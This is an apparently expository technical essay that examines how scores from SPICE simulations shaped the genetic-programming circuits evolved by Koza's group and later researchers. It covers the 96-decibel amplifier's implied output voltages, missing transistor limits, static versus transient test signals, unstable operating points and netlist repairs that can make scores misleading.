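A defect in the scoring formula, not in SPICE, explains why tens of generations of selection did so little to reduce the offset. SPICE computed the offset for every candidate, and the group reported it for the best one, so an engineer reading the result can see immediately that the output does not rest at zero.

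### A sweep that implies hundreds of volts

The published sweep is hard to reconcile with the published gain. At a gain of 64,860, a 10-millivolt input would produce an output of about 649 volts, and sweeping the input from −10 to +10 millivolts would produce an output range of nearly 1,300 volts.

Op-amps of the period usually ran on supplies of +15 and −15 volts. With a constant input, a network of resistors and transistors can't produce a voltage outside the range of its supplies. On 15-volt supplies, the output could change by at most 30 volts over the whole sweep, which limits the slope to 1,500 (63.5 decibels). The amplification penalty alone would then be at least 998,500.

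The actual score was 938,427. Penalties can't be negative, so the gain used to compute it must have been at least 61,573. The high figure therefore can't have come from a separate, more delicate measurement after the run. Even if the group calculated gain as the slope between neighboring points 5 millivolts apart, the outputs at those two points would have to differ by more than 300 volts.

The simplest explanation is that the sweep was narrower than the published ±10 millivolts. That range suits the 60-decibel task, where it requires outputs of ±10 volts, and the description may have carried over from that task. At the higher gain, a sweep of ±10 microvolts would require outputs of only ±0.65 volts, which any ordinary supply allows.

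If the range is correct, the simulation must have contained either supplies of several hundred volts or a solution that SPICE should have rejected. The amplifier would then be a simulator artifact, because manufacturers rate both transistor types for no more than 40 volts between collector and emitter. The inconsistency is inferred from the score, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Rerunning the netlist at the five stated inputs would resolve the question in seconds.

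### Is an offset of 7.44 volts acceptable?

Koza and colleagues called the 96-decibel amplifier's offset acceptable. They had ended their account of the 60-decibel amplifier in the same way, claiming "low distortion and acceptable bias", although that amplifier's offset was 37 times smaller and its distortion 42 times smaller.

How much the 7.44-volt output offset limits the signal depends on the supply voltages. Assuming ±15-volt supplies, the output rests about halfway to one supply, so a signal can swing only about 7.5 volts in that direction before clipping, half of what a centered output would allow. The offset would be impossible with 5-volt supplies and would hardly matter with supplies much higher than 15 volts.

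A better argument for the group's view is that the evolved amplifier does well by the usual measure of offset. Engineers divide an op-amp's output offset by its gain, which gives the input voltage that would produce the same output. For this amplifier the result is 0.11 millivolts, lower than the 0.20 millivolts of the 60-decibel circuit. Many commercial op-amps have offsets of a millivolt or more by this measure, and at a gain of 64,860 a millivolt would drive the output to one of the supplies.

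Feedback would make the advantage usable. With a 100-kilohm feedback resistor, the gain would fall to just under 1,000 and the output offset to roughly 0.11 volts. Distortion would fall by a factor of about 66, to roughly 0.1% for the same output amplitude at low frequencies. The offset and distortion would both be slightly better than those of the amplifier Koza's group evolved for a gain of 1,000. These estimates are illustrative and assume that the 96-decibel circuit would remain stable with much more feedback than it had in the fixture.

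The evolved amplifier may oscillate when used with feedback. Each transistor stage delays the signal slightly, and at some frequency the total delay turns corrective feedback into reinforcing feedback. If the gain around the loop is still above 1 at that frequency, the amplifier oscillates. Designers of commercial op-amps usually add a capacitor to reduce the gain before this happens. A five-point DC sweep does not measure delay, so selection could not favor circuits that tolerate strong feedback.

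The low offset is also less certain than the distortion figure. In the netlist, every 2N3904 has the same parameters and every transistor is at the same temperature. Two real transistors from the same bag can need base voltages that differ by several millivolts to carry the same current. A mismatch of 1 millivolt at the input is about nine times the amplifier's simulated offset of 0.11 millivolts. In the original fixture, it would push the output to a supply rail, and the amplifier would stop amplifying until someone adjusted it. The simulated offset is therefore a poor guide to what a builder would measure, but this doesn't show that the evolved topology is bad, because every op-amp has the same problem when it runs with almost no feedback.

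"Low distortion" is harder to defend. A listener would easily hear 7.07% distortion in an audio signal, and a designer who needed the full gain of 64,860 could not use feedback to reduce the distortion, because feedback would also reduce the gain. The description is fair only for an op-amp that will run with feedback at a much lower gain.

### Limits that the transistor model lacks

The usual SPICE model of a bipolar transistor, the kind used here, is the Gummel–Poon model, which two Bell Labs engineers published in 1970. In normal amplifying operation its collector current is approximately

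I_C = (I_S / q_b) · exp(V_BE / V_T)

V_BE is the voltage between base and emitter, V_T is about 26 millivolts at 27 °C, and I_S is a constant, a few millionths of a nanoampere for a 2N3904. The factor q_b is near 1 at low currents and rises at high ones, where each additional millivolt therefore adds proportionally less current. This makes the model quite accurate over the range in which engineers use the transistor. But q_b only slows the current's growth, and the equation has a solution for any current, including ones that would melt the connecting wires.

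A small circuit, separate from the evolved amplifier, illustrates how large a simulated current can become without a limit. The collector of a 2N3904 connects directly to a 15-volt supply, its emitter to ground, and its base to the same supply through a 1,000-ohm resistor. About 14 milliamperes flow into the base. With the parameters that simulator libraries commonly supply for this transistor, the model gives a collector current of about 0.59 amperes. The current gain drops from several hundred to about 42, so the model does reflect that the transistor is far outside its best range. The table compares this circuit with typical datasheet limits.

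| Quantity | 2N3904 datasheet limit | Illustrative circuit in SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous collector current | 0.2 A | 0.59 A |
| Power dissipation at room temperature | 0.625 W | 8.9 W |
| Internal temperature | 150 °C | 27 °C |

The temperature in the last row is the simulator's fixed setting. A 2N3904 in its plastic case warms by about 200 °C for each watt it dissipates, so 8.9 watts would heat it by nearly 1,800 °C. A real transistor would fail long before that. SPICE reports a normal operating point and no error, and the dissipation doesn't affect the score.

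Genetic programming can easily produce such connections. One of the functions that Koza and colleagues list for their transistor circuits inserts an npn transistor with its collector tied directly to the positive supply, and another inserts one with its emitter tied directly to ground. These are reasonable building blocks, since many good output stages have a collector tied to the supply, but a human designer who used one would also make sure that something else limited the current.

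Self-heating affects a high-gain amplifier at power levels far too low to damage its transistors. At constant current, a transistor's base-emitter voltage falls about 2 millivolts per degree Celsius of warming. If one input transistor dissipates 5 milliwatts more than its partner, it runs about 1 °C hotter, and the resulting 2-millivolt shift is about 17 times the evolved amplifier's simulated offset. This can happen with both transistors below a tenth of their power limit. A fixed-temperature model leaves out this drift, whether the amplifier was evolved or designed by a person.

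Whether a simulation includes breakdown depends more on the choice of model. Breakdown is the sudden, large current that flows when the reverse voltage across a transistor junction exceeds a limit. The basic Gummel–Poon model omits it, although some simulators add it, and newer models such as VBIC and HICUM cover its onset as well as self-heating. On 15-volt supplies, a 2N3904 is fairly safe between collector and emitter, where its limit is 40 volts. Its reverse limit between emitter and base is only 6 volts, and the 2N3906's is 5.

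Koza and colleagues implemented a diode as a transistor with its collector connected to its base. This increases the risk of breakdown, because any reverse voltage falls across the emitter–base junction, the weakest one in the transistor. In SPICE, such a diode could block 10 volts with almost no leakage, while the built version would conduct. The common 1N4148 diode withstands at least 75 volts, so a builder could repair an evolved circuit of this kind by substituting separate diodes, without changing its topology.

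A simulation can enforce these limits with its existing transistor model. When SPICE solves for the operating point, it computes the voltage across every junction and the current into every terminal. A few lines of code could compare these values with the datasheet and worsen the score of any candidate that exceeds a limit. Unlike a second analysis, this check would add almost nothing to the computing time. Drift still requires a more detailed model, because heating changes the simulation's results rather than only disqualifying the circuit.

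### Supply current and other quantities outside the score

Koza and colleagues derived every penalty for the 60-decibel amplifier from five constant output voltages, and the 96-decibel score has the same form. Such a score leaves out supply current, power supply rejection and slew rate.

Power supply rejection is an amplifier's ability to keep variations in its supply out of its output. The supplies in the netlist are perfectly steady, but a real one may carry several millivolts of ripple at 100 or 120 Hz, well within this amplifier's bandwidth. If a thousandth of a 5-millivolt ripple reached the input stage, the output would contain about 0.3 volts of hum. Slew rate, the fastest change the output can make, is less of a worry than ripple in a circuit with so much gain. Reproducing a 1,000 Hz signal with a 7-volt peak requires a slew rate of 0.044 volts per microsecond, which is easy for most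 op-amps.

The group usually repeats its simulations in MicroSim, but this doesn't reveal excessive current. MicroSim's supplies and transistor models have no current limit either, so an amplifier that draws several amperes performs equally well there.

The evidence doesn't show that the amplifier drew an unreasonable current. High gain does not imply a high current. In a simple stage with a resistor between the collector and the supply, the gain is roughly the voltage across that resistor divided by 26 millivolts. With 7.5 volts across it, the gain is about 290, whether the current is a microampere or an ampere. Two such stages in a row could in principle exceed 96 decibels while drawing less than a milliampere.

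Selection did not take current into account, so the amplifier could have drawn a modest current or an absurdly large one. Koza's group began excluding circuits that drew enormous currents only in its later work on patented circuits. Determining how much current the 96-decibel amplifier drew requires only the netlist, the supply voltages and one operating-point calculation.

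## Cube-root and square-root circuits scored on static voltages

Koza's group scored the 96-decibel amplifier on its output at five constant inputs. In 1997 the group similarly tested computational circuits, whose output voltage is a mathematical function of the input voltage, but at more input voltages. A cube-root circuit, for example, should output 0.5 volts when its input is 0.125 volts. *Iterative Refinement of Computational Circuits using Genetic Programming*, by Streeter, Keane and Koza, explains that such circuits can work at frequencies too high for digital processing and can avoid converting a signal to digital form and back just for one function. Engineers find them hard to design because each function usually needs its own trick with the physics of transistors.

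### The 1997 cube-root circuit

The evolved cube-root circuit has 36 transistors, two diodes and 12 resistors. SPICE ran a DC sweep at 21 inputs, 25 millivolts apart, from −250 to +250 millivolts. The score was the sum of the output's deviations from the exact cube root, and any deviation of more than 1% counted tenfold.

Eleven years later, Sapargaliyev and Kalganova reused this score in *Unconstrained evolution of analogue computational “QR” circuit with oscillating length representation* and traced the progress of the original run. The best random circuit had three components and scored 77.7. An 18-component circuit reached 26.7 in generation 17, and the final circuit reached 1.68 in generation 60, after about 38 million evaluations.

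A circuit with no output would score 99.2 by the same formula, so 1.68 is a close fit. Given the weights, that score implies an average error of between 8 and 12 millivolts, on outputs that range from −630 to +630 millivolts. The circuit was not accurate to within 1% at every point, because one that was could score at most 0.1.

Equally spaced test points suit the cube root poorly because the function is steepest at zero. Between inputs of 0 and 25 millivolts, the correct output climbs from 0 to 292 millivolts, which is 46% of the positive range, with no test point in between. A circuit's output could jump or dip there without lowering its score. A few extra test points near zero would have covered this interval.

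### What a static curve leaves open

Adding a 1-microfarad capacitor across the circuit's 1,000-ohm load would not change the DC sweep, but after a sudden change at the input, the output may then take almost 5 milliseconds to come within 1% of its new value. The sweep also doesn't show any overshoot or ringing before the output settles.

The evolved circuit contains no capacitors, so its delays come from the capacitance of its transistors, a few picofarads each. Charging 4 picofarads through a megohm to within 1% takes about 18 microseconds. A circuit like this is probably fast enough for a temperature sensor but may be far too slow for the high-frequency work that is the main argument for analog computation. The static score did not favor faster circuits.

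Inputs beyond 250 millivolts don't affect the score either. The correct output at 300 millivolts is 669 millivolts, but a circuit's output could jump to several volts at 260 millivolts without changing its score. The direction of the sweep can also matter, because some circuits have two stable outputs for the same input, and which one appears depends on whether the input rose or fell to that value. SPICE normally starts solving each point of a sweep from the previous point's solution, so a rising sweep can follow one branch smoothly and never show the other.

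The score could not have detected these faults, but none of this is evidence that the 1997 circuit has them. Some have appeared in hardware. A later group evolved logic gates on real transistors, and the gates worked only at the tested speed.

### An operating point that a circuit cannot hold

Instability is potentially worse than slowness, and a ring of three inverting stages is a simple example. When the input of a stage rises, its output falls by A times as much, with a lag that has time constant τ. Each stage drives the next, and the last drives the first. If v₁ and v₂ are small departures from the operating point at the input and output of one stage, then

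τ · dv₂/dt = −v₂ − A·v₁

The operating-point calculation sets the derivatives to zero. One trip around the ring then gives v₁ = −A³·v₁, whose only solution is v₁ = 0. The ring therefore has exactly one operating point, which SPICE finds easily.

With the derivatives restored, departures change over time as e^(st), where

(1 + sτ)³ = −A³

One solution, sτ = −1 − A, dies away. The other two are

sτ = (A/2 − 1) ± i·(√3/2)·A

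and their real part is positive whenever A exceeds 2. Any departure then grows into an oscillation. With A = 10 and τ = 1 microsecond, a disturbance of 1 microvolt reaches 1 volt in about 3.5 microseconds. Electrical noise always supplies such a disturbance in a real circuit, whereas a DC sweep contains none. Engineers build this ring on purpose when they want an oscillator.

Circuit theorists had described the danger before Koza's group evolved the cube-root circuit. Green and Willson, in *Determining when a DC operating point is unstable* (1991), showed that an ordinary operating-point analysis provides enough information to identify some unstable points. In *An algorithm for identifying unstable operating points using SPICE* (1995), they warned that a point can look correct in simulation but be unobservable in the built circuit.

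Unstable operating points are not rare. In *(Almost) half of any circuit's operating points are unstable*, Green and Willson (1994) proved that, borderline cases aside, at least (n − 1)/2 of a circuit's n operating points are unstable. A ring of two inverting stages, the basis of computer memory cells, can have three operating points: the stored 0, the stored 1, and an unstable balance between them.

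The theorem does not identify the three-stage ring's operating point as unstable, because with n = 1 it requires no unstable points. Tests based only on the DC equations can miss this instability for a related reason. Green and Willson (1992), in *How to identify unstable DC operating points*, used those equations to sort operating points into "unstable" and "potentially stable". Biolek, in *Identification of Unstable dc Operating Points*, showed that the test is equivalent to checking the sign of a determinant of the linearized circuit, and that some unstable points pass it. For the two-stage ring, which is a memory cell, the determinant is 1 − A². This is negative when A exceeds 1, so the test detects the unstable balance point. For the three-stage ring, the determinant is 1 + A³, which is positive at any gain, so the test misses the oscillator.

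Some simulators detect such circuits by accident. *DC Operating Point*, a page in the manual for the commercial simulator SIMetrix, describes a fallback method that searches for the operating point by simulating a gradual start. If this search runs out of iterations, the circuit is very likely oscillating or entering an unstable region. In genetic programming, the failed simulation would give the circuit a very bad score. But a solver that finds the balance point directly does not reveal the problem.

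A network of 36 transistors can contain many feedback loops, and the static score did not select against loops that oscillate. It is not known whether the cube-root circuit contains such a loop. A transient simulation with realistic transistor capacitances, started by a small disturbance, could largely settle the question.

### A small-signal output larger than the supply

AC small-signal analysis adds information about speed, but a score based on its output voltage would have a different weakness. The slope of the cube root at an input v is

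1 / (3·v^(2/3))

which is 33 at 1 millivolt and 0.84 at 250 millivolts. Users commonly set the AC source to 1 volt, because the output in volts then equals the gain. For a perfect cube-root circuit resting at an input of 1 millivolt, SPICE would therefore give an output of 33 volts, even if the supplies were only +15 and −15 volts. The correct output for a real 1-volt input is 1 volt.

The figure of 33 is correct as a slope, since a 1-microvolt change at the input produces a change of about 33 microvolts at the output. It becomes an artifact only when a score treats it as a voltage the circuit can deliver. Running the analysis at each of the 21 inputs would have been a reasonable way to measure bandwidth, while the static sweep still checked accuracy. Koza's group later combined several kinds of analysis this way in a 16-part score for an amplifier.

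### Scoring with voltages that change

Mydlowec and Koza (2000), from the same group, wrote in *Use of Time-Domain Simulations in Automatic Synthesis of Computational Circuits Using GP* that DC sweeps take much less computing time but do not necessarily lead to robust circuits that compute the right function over time. They scored candidates on several transient simulations instead, and evolved squaring, square-root and multiplier circuits and a lag circuit.

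The lag circuit, which comes from control engineering, shows most plainly why they needed a transient analysis. Its output should follow the input gradually, but at constant voltages a lag circuit with a gain of 1 behaves just like a piece of wire, so a DC sweep cannot test for the lag.

In later figures for the other circuits, the square-root circuit has 39 components and an average error of 20 millivolts, and the squaring circuit has 37 components and an average error of 27 millivolts. These errors are not directly comparable with the 1997 results because the test signals differed.

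Streeter and colleagues describe the two signals that the group used in 2002. One rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 volt in 1 second, and the other falls from 1 volt to 0 in 100 seconds. SPICE computed 100 time steps for each. The score was again the sum of the deviations, with those outside 1% multiplied by ten.

Testing with both ramps is better than testing with either alone. During the rising ramp, the input in volts equals the elapsed time in seconds, so a circuit could ignore its input and produce the correct curve from time alone. The same circuit would fail on the slower, falling ramp. A circuit whose output depends on whether the input is rising or falling would probably fail the combined test too.

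But both ramps are very slow for transistors. If a squaring circuit responds 1 millisecond late, its output near the top of the rising ramp is off by only 2 millivolts, well within the 1% limit of 10 millivolts. The ramps also have no sudden steps, so they do not measure settling. Streeter and colleagues gave high-frequency signal processing as a use for these circuits, but a circuit that fails at a few hundred hertz would pass their scoring.

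Slow ramps can hide an oscillation. The recorded points on the rising ramp are 10 milliseconds apart, and SPICE may take internal steps nearly that long if the voltages change smoothly. For the three-stage ring with A = 10 and τ = 1 microsecond, the trapezoidal formula, SPICE's usual way of advancing time, would make a small disturbance grow by only about 0.002% in a 10-millisecond step. The backward Euler formula, a common alternative, would shrink it by a factor of about 95,000. In hardware, the disturbance would grow into a full-sized oscillation within microseconds.

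The 2002 test fixture also made the task easier through its source resistance of 1 microohm and load of 1 gigaohm. The source was nearly ideal, and the output had to supply only about a billionth of an ampere. The 1,000-ohm source and load of the earlier task are much closer to ordinary use. A circuit from the 2002 runs might need an extra amplifier to drive an ordinary load.

Limited computing power partly explains these compromises. Two ramps of 100 steps require 200 solutions per candidate, compared with 21 for the static sweep. In *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004) linked the progress of their results, from toy problems onward, to successive increases in computing power. Steep edges would have made SPICE take many more short steps, but it would have been feasible to apply one fast pulse to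 only the best circuit of a run.

### Evolving a correction for the remaining error

Streeter and colleagues used the ramps to test a method they called iterative refinement. If an evolved circuit produces a₀(x) when the target is f(x), its error is f(x) − a₀(x). A second run of genetic programming evolves a circuit whose output approximates that error, and adding the two outputs gives a more accurate result. Further runs can do the same for the error that remains.

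They first tried the idea on formulas for the sine function, scored at 100 equally spaced values of x between 0 and π/2. The average error fell from 4.6 millionths to 6.3 billionths over five runs. A sixth run improved the score again. But when they used the mathematics program Maple to integrate the error over the whole interval, the average was about 350 times worse than before, because the new formula had a large spike between two of the 100 test points.

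This is the same gap as in the cube-root test, but with no circuit, device model or solver involved. The search had reduced the errors at the test points to almost nothing, so a formula could score slightly better at those points even if its error spiked between them. More test points make such spikes less likely but do not rule them out. Checking the winning formula at points not used for scoring, as Streeter and colleagues did, takes less computation than adding test points.

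They then refined three computational circuits and stopped each series when a run improved accuracy by 5% or less:

| Function | Initial average error | Final average error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 46.8 mV | 5.56 mV | 8.4 times |
| Square root | 11.8 mV | 3.40 mV | 3.5 times |
| Cubing | 22.3 mV | 17.1 mV | 1.3 times |

Nearly all the gain for squaring and the square root came from the first correction. Streeter and colleagues acknowledged having no evidence that refinement used computing time better than a single longer run would have.

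Their best-known result started from a low-voltage generator, patented by Cipriani and Takeshian in 2000, whose output current is approximately the cube of its input current. Streeter and colleagues simulated it from the patent's schematic with a 2-volt supply, and adjusted the ramps so that the correct output ran from 0 to 2 volts. After 147 generations, an evolved correction circuit had reduced the average error from 7.13 to 0.99 millivolts, a factor of 7.2. The combined circuit also outperformed the patented one on various signals the search had not used, which is good evidence that the improvement was not confined to the two ramps.

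A further correction lowered the error on the ramps to 0.92 millivolts, but the designers found sharp spikes in the output, which they took as a sign of instability. Averaging the error over time steps had concealed this fault, which the designers reported themselves. On new signals this version was generally no better than the previous one. They kept 7.2 as their result and did not claim the extra 7%.

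The factor of 7.2 holds for the simulated pair of circuits but might be smaller in hardware. The test fixture combined the two outputs with a voltage-addition block. A real adder with a gain error of 0.1% would be off by 2 millivolts at the top of the range, twice the average error of the refined circuit. The correction circuit also cancels a specific error curve, which averages 7 millivolts, and would no longer match it if a few degrees of warming changed the curve. The ramp tests covered neither adder error nor temperature changes.

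The comparison also does not account for size. By a later count, the refined circuit has 47 components and the patented one has 12. An engineer allowed 35 more components could presumably have improved the patented circuit too, though perhaps not by imitating such an irregular error curve.

### Transient tests with transistors that store no charge

In 2008, Sapargaliyev and Kalganova of Brunel University evolved a cube-root circuit on the same 21-point DC sweep that Koza's group had used. They used an evolutionary strategy, a simpler search that uses mutation without crossover. Their best result from 20 runs had 38 components and a score of 2.27, somewhat worse than the 1.68 of the 1997 circuit, but it took about 4 million evaluations instead of 38 million. They did not test stability against temperature, supply voltage or noise, and wrote that achieving that stability would take a second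 evolutionary process.

Sapargaliyev and Kalganova later evolved square-root, squaring, cube-root and cubing circuits and scored them with a transient analysis, at 21 points along a single rising input ramp. The ramp ran from 0 to 500 millivolts for the square-root circuit and from −250 to +250 millivolts for the others. They preferred transient analysis partly because SPICE rejected fewer candidates with it, and partly because they expected it to produce more robust circuits.

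Their transistor model made the second expectation impossible to meet. They used the simulator's default parameters, which set the junction capacitances and transit times to zero, so the transistors stored no charge and responded instantly. If a circuit contains only resistors and such transistors, its equations have no time derivatives, and a transient analysis is a DC sweep with time on the horizontal axis.

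They also ran the published circuits of Koza's group in their simulator under both analyses. The results were identical for every circuit, but the model guarantees this for circuits of resistors and transistors, so the agreement does not show that static scoring was harmless. They reproduced the published scores exactly for some of the 1997 circuits, which suggests that the 1997 runs also used the default transistors. If so, a transient analysis in 1997 would have shown nothing about speed either, unless the group had also changed the model.

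Their scores for the various circuits are easier to judge beside the score of a circuit with no output, which follows from the same formula:

| Function | 1997 circuit | Mydlowec and Koza's circuit | Sapargaliyev and Kalganova's circuit | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 3.855 | 70.403 | 0.194 | 97.5 |
| Squaring | did not converge | 4.812 | 0.0302 | 4.8125 |
| Cube root | 1.68 | – | 0.251 | 99.2 |
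| Cubing | 0.0219 | – | 0.0061 | 0.945 |

The squaring circuit that Mydlowec and Koza had evolved with transient analysis scored 4.812, which is what a circuit with zero output would score. The squares of the 21 inputs add up to 0.48125 volts, and the tenfold penalty raises that to 4.8125. The circuit therefore almost certainly produced no useful output in the new simulation, and the square-root circuit from the same work did little better. The claimed 159-fold improvement in the squaring score is measured against this failed result.

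The cause could be a copying error, a different fixture or the transistor model, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Koza's group used models of the 2N3904 and 2N3906 in its 2002 runs. At the same current, a default transistor needs about 0.11 volts more between base and emitter than a simulated 2N3904, which is enough to upset a circuit whose output spans less than a volt. If the transistor model is the cause, the circuits depended on particular transistor parameters, which would be a weakness.

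The average errors in the same comparison also need care. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova obtained most of them by dividing the score by 21 without removing the tenfold penalties. They list 80 millivolts for the 1997 cube-root circuit, but its actual average error is the 8 to 12 millivolts calculated above. They also say that the patented cubing circuit's error of 7.13 millivolts is 25 times their own circuit's 0.29 millivolts. But the patented circuit had to produce outputs of up to 2 volts, while theirs had to produce at most 15.6 millivolts. On their test, a circuit that always output zero would have an unweighted average error of 4.5 millivolts and would appear more accurate than the patented design. As a share of the full output range, the patented circuit's error is 0.36%, and theirs is between 0.1% and 0.9%, depending on how many points incurred the penalty.

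Their scores are still much better than those of the 1997 circuits on the same voltages, and the square-root circuit has about a third as many components. The tests don't cover anything that depends on stored charge, or the effects of temperature, supply variations and differences between transistors. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova say that lack of robustness is the main drawback of their approach and that the circuits need further refinement.

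The choice of test signals mattered a great deal for another of their circuits, which converts the time between two pulses into a voltage and includes capacitors that make transient analysis necessary. When they scored its second half on three time intervals, the evolved circuit failed at other intervals, and five were also too few. The circuit generalized only with six or more, and they chose seven as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. For the computational circuits, they considered a single ramp sufficient.

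## Netlists that SPICE could not solve or solved unreliably

A circuit gets a meaningful score only if SPICE can solve its equations, and a random netlist often leads to equations with no solution or infinitely many. Koza's group penalized some of these netlists and repaired others before simulation. A penalty can lead the search to discard a good design, and a repair can itself determine the voltages that earn the circuit a good score.

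### From a netlist to a set of voltages

SPICE gives a number to each point where components meet, called a node, and sets one of them, ground, to 0 volts. For every other node it writes an equation that balances the currents flowing in and out. If only resistors and current sources meet at node k, the equation is

Σⱼ (vₖ − vⱼ) / Rₖⱼ = iₖ

where vⱼ is the voltage of a neighboring node, Rₖⱼ is the resistance between the two, and iₖ is the current that sources feed into node k. Each voltage source or inductor adds one unknown, its own current, and one more equation. For a circuit of resistors and sources, all the equations are linear and SPICE solves them in one pass.

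Diodes and transistors have curved characteristics, so SPICE solves their circuits by Newton's method. It guesses the voltages and replaces each curve with its tangent at the guess. For a diode with current I(v) and a guess v₀, the tangent is

I(v) ≈ I(v₀) + g·(v − v₀)

where g is the slope of the curve at v₀. SPICE solves the resulting linear circuit, uses its voltages as the next guess, and repeats.

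Plain Newton iteration can fail even in a tiny circuit. In a circuit with a 5-volt source, a 1,000-ohm resistor and a diode with a saturation current of 10⁻¹⁴ amperes, the correct diode voltage is 0.69 volts. At a first guess of 0 volts the diode hardly conducts, so the tangent gives a next guess of the full 5 volts. The exponential formula then gives a current of about 10⁷⁰ amperes. Each further step lowers the voltage by only 26 millivolts, so the iteration would need about 167 steps, but SPICE stops after 100 by default. In practice, SPICE starts each junction near its usual forward voltage and limits how far the voltage can move in one step, which reduces the number of steps to about six. A circuit with 36 interacting transistors is much harder to solve, and these precautions don't always work.

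When SPICE stops, the error is usually far smaller than the last step, because the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step close to a solution. But in a circuit on the verge of gaining or losing an operating point, each step only halves the error, so the remaining error is as large as the last step. The 0.1% tolerance allows that step to reach 1 millivolt on a 1-volt node.

### Floating nodes, loops and GMIN

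Newton's method fails when its linear equations are singular, meaning that they don't determine every unknown. A common cause is a floating node, which has no path for direct current to ground. The node between two capacitors in series is an example. No current flows through a capacitor at constant voltage, so the node's equation is 0·v = 0, which any voltage satisfies. A node connected only to the gates of MOSFETs also floats, because a layer of insulation separates the gate, the controlling terminal, from the rest of the transistor. The nodes in a ring of resistors connected to nothing else float too, because the equations determine the differences between their voltages but not the voltages themselves.

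Some loops of ideal components leave currents undetermined. Two ideal inductors in parallel act as plain wires at DC, so the equations determine their total current but not how it divides between them. Koza's PARALLEL0 function can create this loop by copying an inductor. In hardware, the resistance of the windings would set how the current divides, so SPICE can fail on a circuit that would work if built. Two ideal voltage sources with different values in parallel give contradictory equations, which have no solution.

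SPICE adds a very small conductance, GMIN, in parallel with every semiconductor junction to help it solve difficult netlists. The default is 10⁻¹² siemens, equivalent to a resistor of a million megohms. If the solver fails, SPICE can temporarily raise this conductance and then lower it in stages. If such a conductance connects a floating node to ground, the equation for the node's voltage v changes from 0·v = 0 to 10⁻¹²·v = 0. SPICE then finds 0 volts, but that value comes from GMIN rather than from anything in the circuit.

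GMIN carries 15 picoamperes across a junction with 15 volts of reverse voltage. SPICE's default transistor has a saturation current of only 0.0001 picoamperes, so nearly all the leakage in such a simulation comes from GMIN. Those 15 picoamperes produce a negligible 15 nanovolts across a 1,000-ohm resistor but 15 millivolts across a 1-gigohm resistor. Part of the output of a circuit that relies on very large resistors can therefore come from a solver setting. Rerunning the simulation with GMIN ten times larger would reveal this.

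### Penalties and repairs in Koza's system

Koza's group gave a score of 100 million to every circuit that SPICE could not simulate. Lower scores were better. A lowpass filter with no output scored 610, and an amplifier with no gain in the 96-decibel run scored about a million. Any circuit that SPICE could simulate, however useless, therefore ranked above every circuit it could not. SPICE could not simulate most of the initial random circuits, but the share must have varied between problems, because the median circuit in the first generation of the lowpass run scored 610, so SPICE must have simulated at least half of that generation.

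Every netlist that SPICE fails to solve gets the same penalty score of 100 million, whether it is contradictory, has two ideal inductors in parallel, or describes a good amplifier on which Newton's method reached its iteration limit. This loses some good candidates, but it can't cause a bad one to rank first.

The system also repaired netlists before simulating them. It removed parts with an unconnected end, which is harmless for a resistor, capacitor or inductor because no current flows through a part with only one connection. If a node had no path to ground, the system connected it to ground through a 1-gigohm resistor, which the group held has no significant effect on the circuit.

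This is correct for the filters. A resistor between two 200-nanofarad capacitors affects only frequencies below about 0.0004 Hz, and the lowest test frequency was 1 Hz. The resistor would change the voltage by less than one part in a million at a node that already has 500 ohms to ground.

The effect is small but no longer negligible for a bipolar transistor, the type used in all the circuits discussed so far. If the base has no other connection and the emitter is at −15 volts, about 14 nanoamperes flow through the repair resistor into the base. With a current gain of 100, the collector current is 1.4 microamperes, which produces 1.4 millivolts across a 1,000-ohm load, roughly a seventh of the 1997 cube-root circuit's average error.

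### An isolated MOSFET gate

The claim fails for a MOSFET whose gate connects only to the repair resistor. The simulated gate draws no current, so there is no voltage across the resistor and the gate stays at exactly 0 volts. An n-channel MOSFET with its source at ground is then off, and a p-channel MOSFET with its source at a 5-volt supply is fully on. A circuit could earn a high score by using the transistor as a switch that is permanently on or off. Tighter tolerances and a second simulator would give the same result as long as the resistor remained in the netlist.

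If this circuit were built without the repair resistor, the gate would float. Its voltage would depend on leakage through the package and circuit board and on any charge picked up during handling. A leakage current of 10 picoamperes into a gate capacitance of 50 picofarads changes the voltage by 0.2 volts per second. The p-channel transistor could be on at power-up and off half a minute later, and humidity could change the timing.

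Soldering in a real 1-gigohm resistor would help only if the board were clean and the transistor leaked little. A leakage of 10 picoamperes would shift the gate voltage by a harmless 10 millivolts, but 10 nanoamperes, which some datasheets allow, would shift it by 10 volts. Connecting the gate directly to ground would be safer and would preserve the simulated behavior.

This hypothetical example suggests an easy test for any evolved MOSFET circuit, which is to move each repair resistor from ground to the positive supply and simulate again. If the score changes, the circuit depends on a part that did not come from the search.

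### Wrong answers that earned high scores

Selection removes circuits whose simulations fail, but it can promote a circuit whose simulation finishes with an answer that is wrong or depends on a solver setting. Designers who later evolved op-amps from trusted building blocks warned that SPICE can give false results. A simulation that finishes without error can also mislead when SPICE correctly computes an unstable balance point, as in the previous section. Few documented cases show an evolved analog circuit scoring well because the solver itself computed a wrong answer, and the candidates from Koza's work are ambiguous.

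SPICE solved the 1997 squaring circuit for Koza's group, but the simulation did not converge when Sapargaliyev and Kalganova ran it eleven or more years later. The result evidently depended on the simulation setup, though a solver setting, a different transistor model or a copying error could explain the difference equally well. The later failure doesn't show that the original voltages were wrong. The 96-decibel amplifier would be a stronger case of an unreliable solution if its published input range is right, because its sweep would then imply outputs of hundreds of volts.

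The clearest evidence comes from digital circuits and a simulator much cruder than SPICE. *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator* (Žaloudek and Sekanina, 2008) reports evolving logic circuits from individual MOSFETs. SPICE was too slow for the number of candidates they wanted to try, so they wrote a simulator that was about 209 times faster on one of their tasks. It represents signals with six levels instead of voltages and currents: strong and weak 1, strong and weak 0, disconnected, and undefined. It traces each signal from the supply or ground through the transistors that are switched on.

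To compensate for the crude model, they restricted the search to designs they considered reasonable. For instance, a transistor's gate could connect only to an input of the circuit, and a p-channel transistor could never connect to ground, because it passes a 0 poorly. They then checked the best designs in SPICE, and the simplest logic gates performed well. The evolved XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, worked with one to ten other gates as a load and with input signals as short as 1.5 nanoseconds.

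Larger circuits did much worse. The counts below follow from the published percentages and numbers of runs.

| Target circuit | Transistor limit | Runs | Perfect score in fast simulator | Also correct in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable NAND/NOR gate | 10 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Two-input multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
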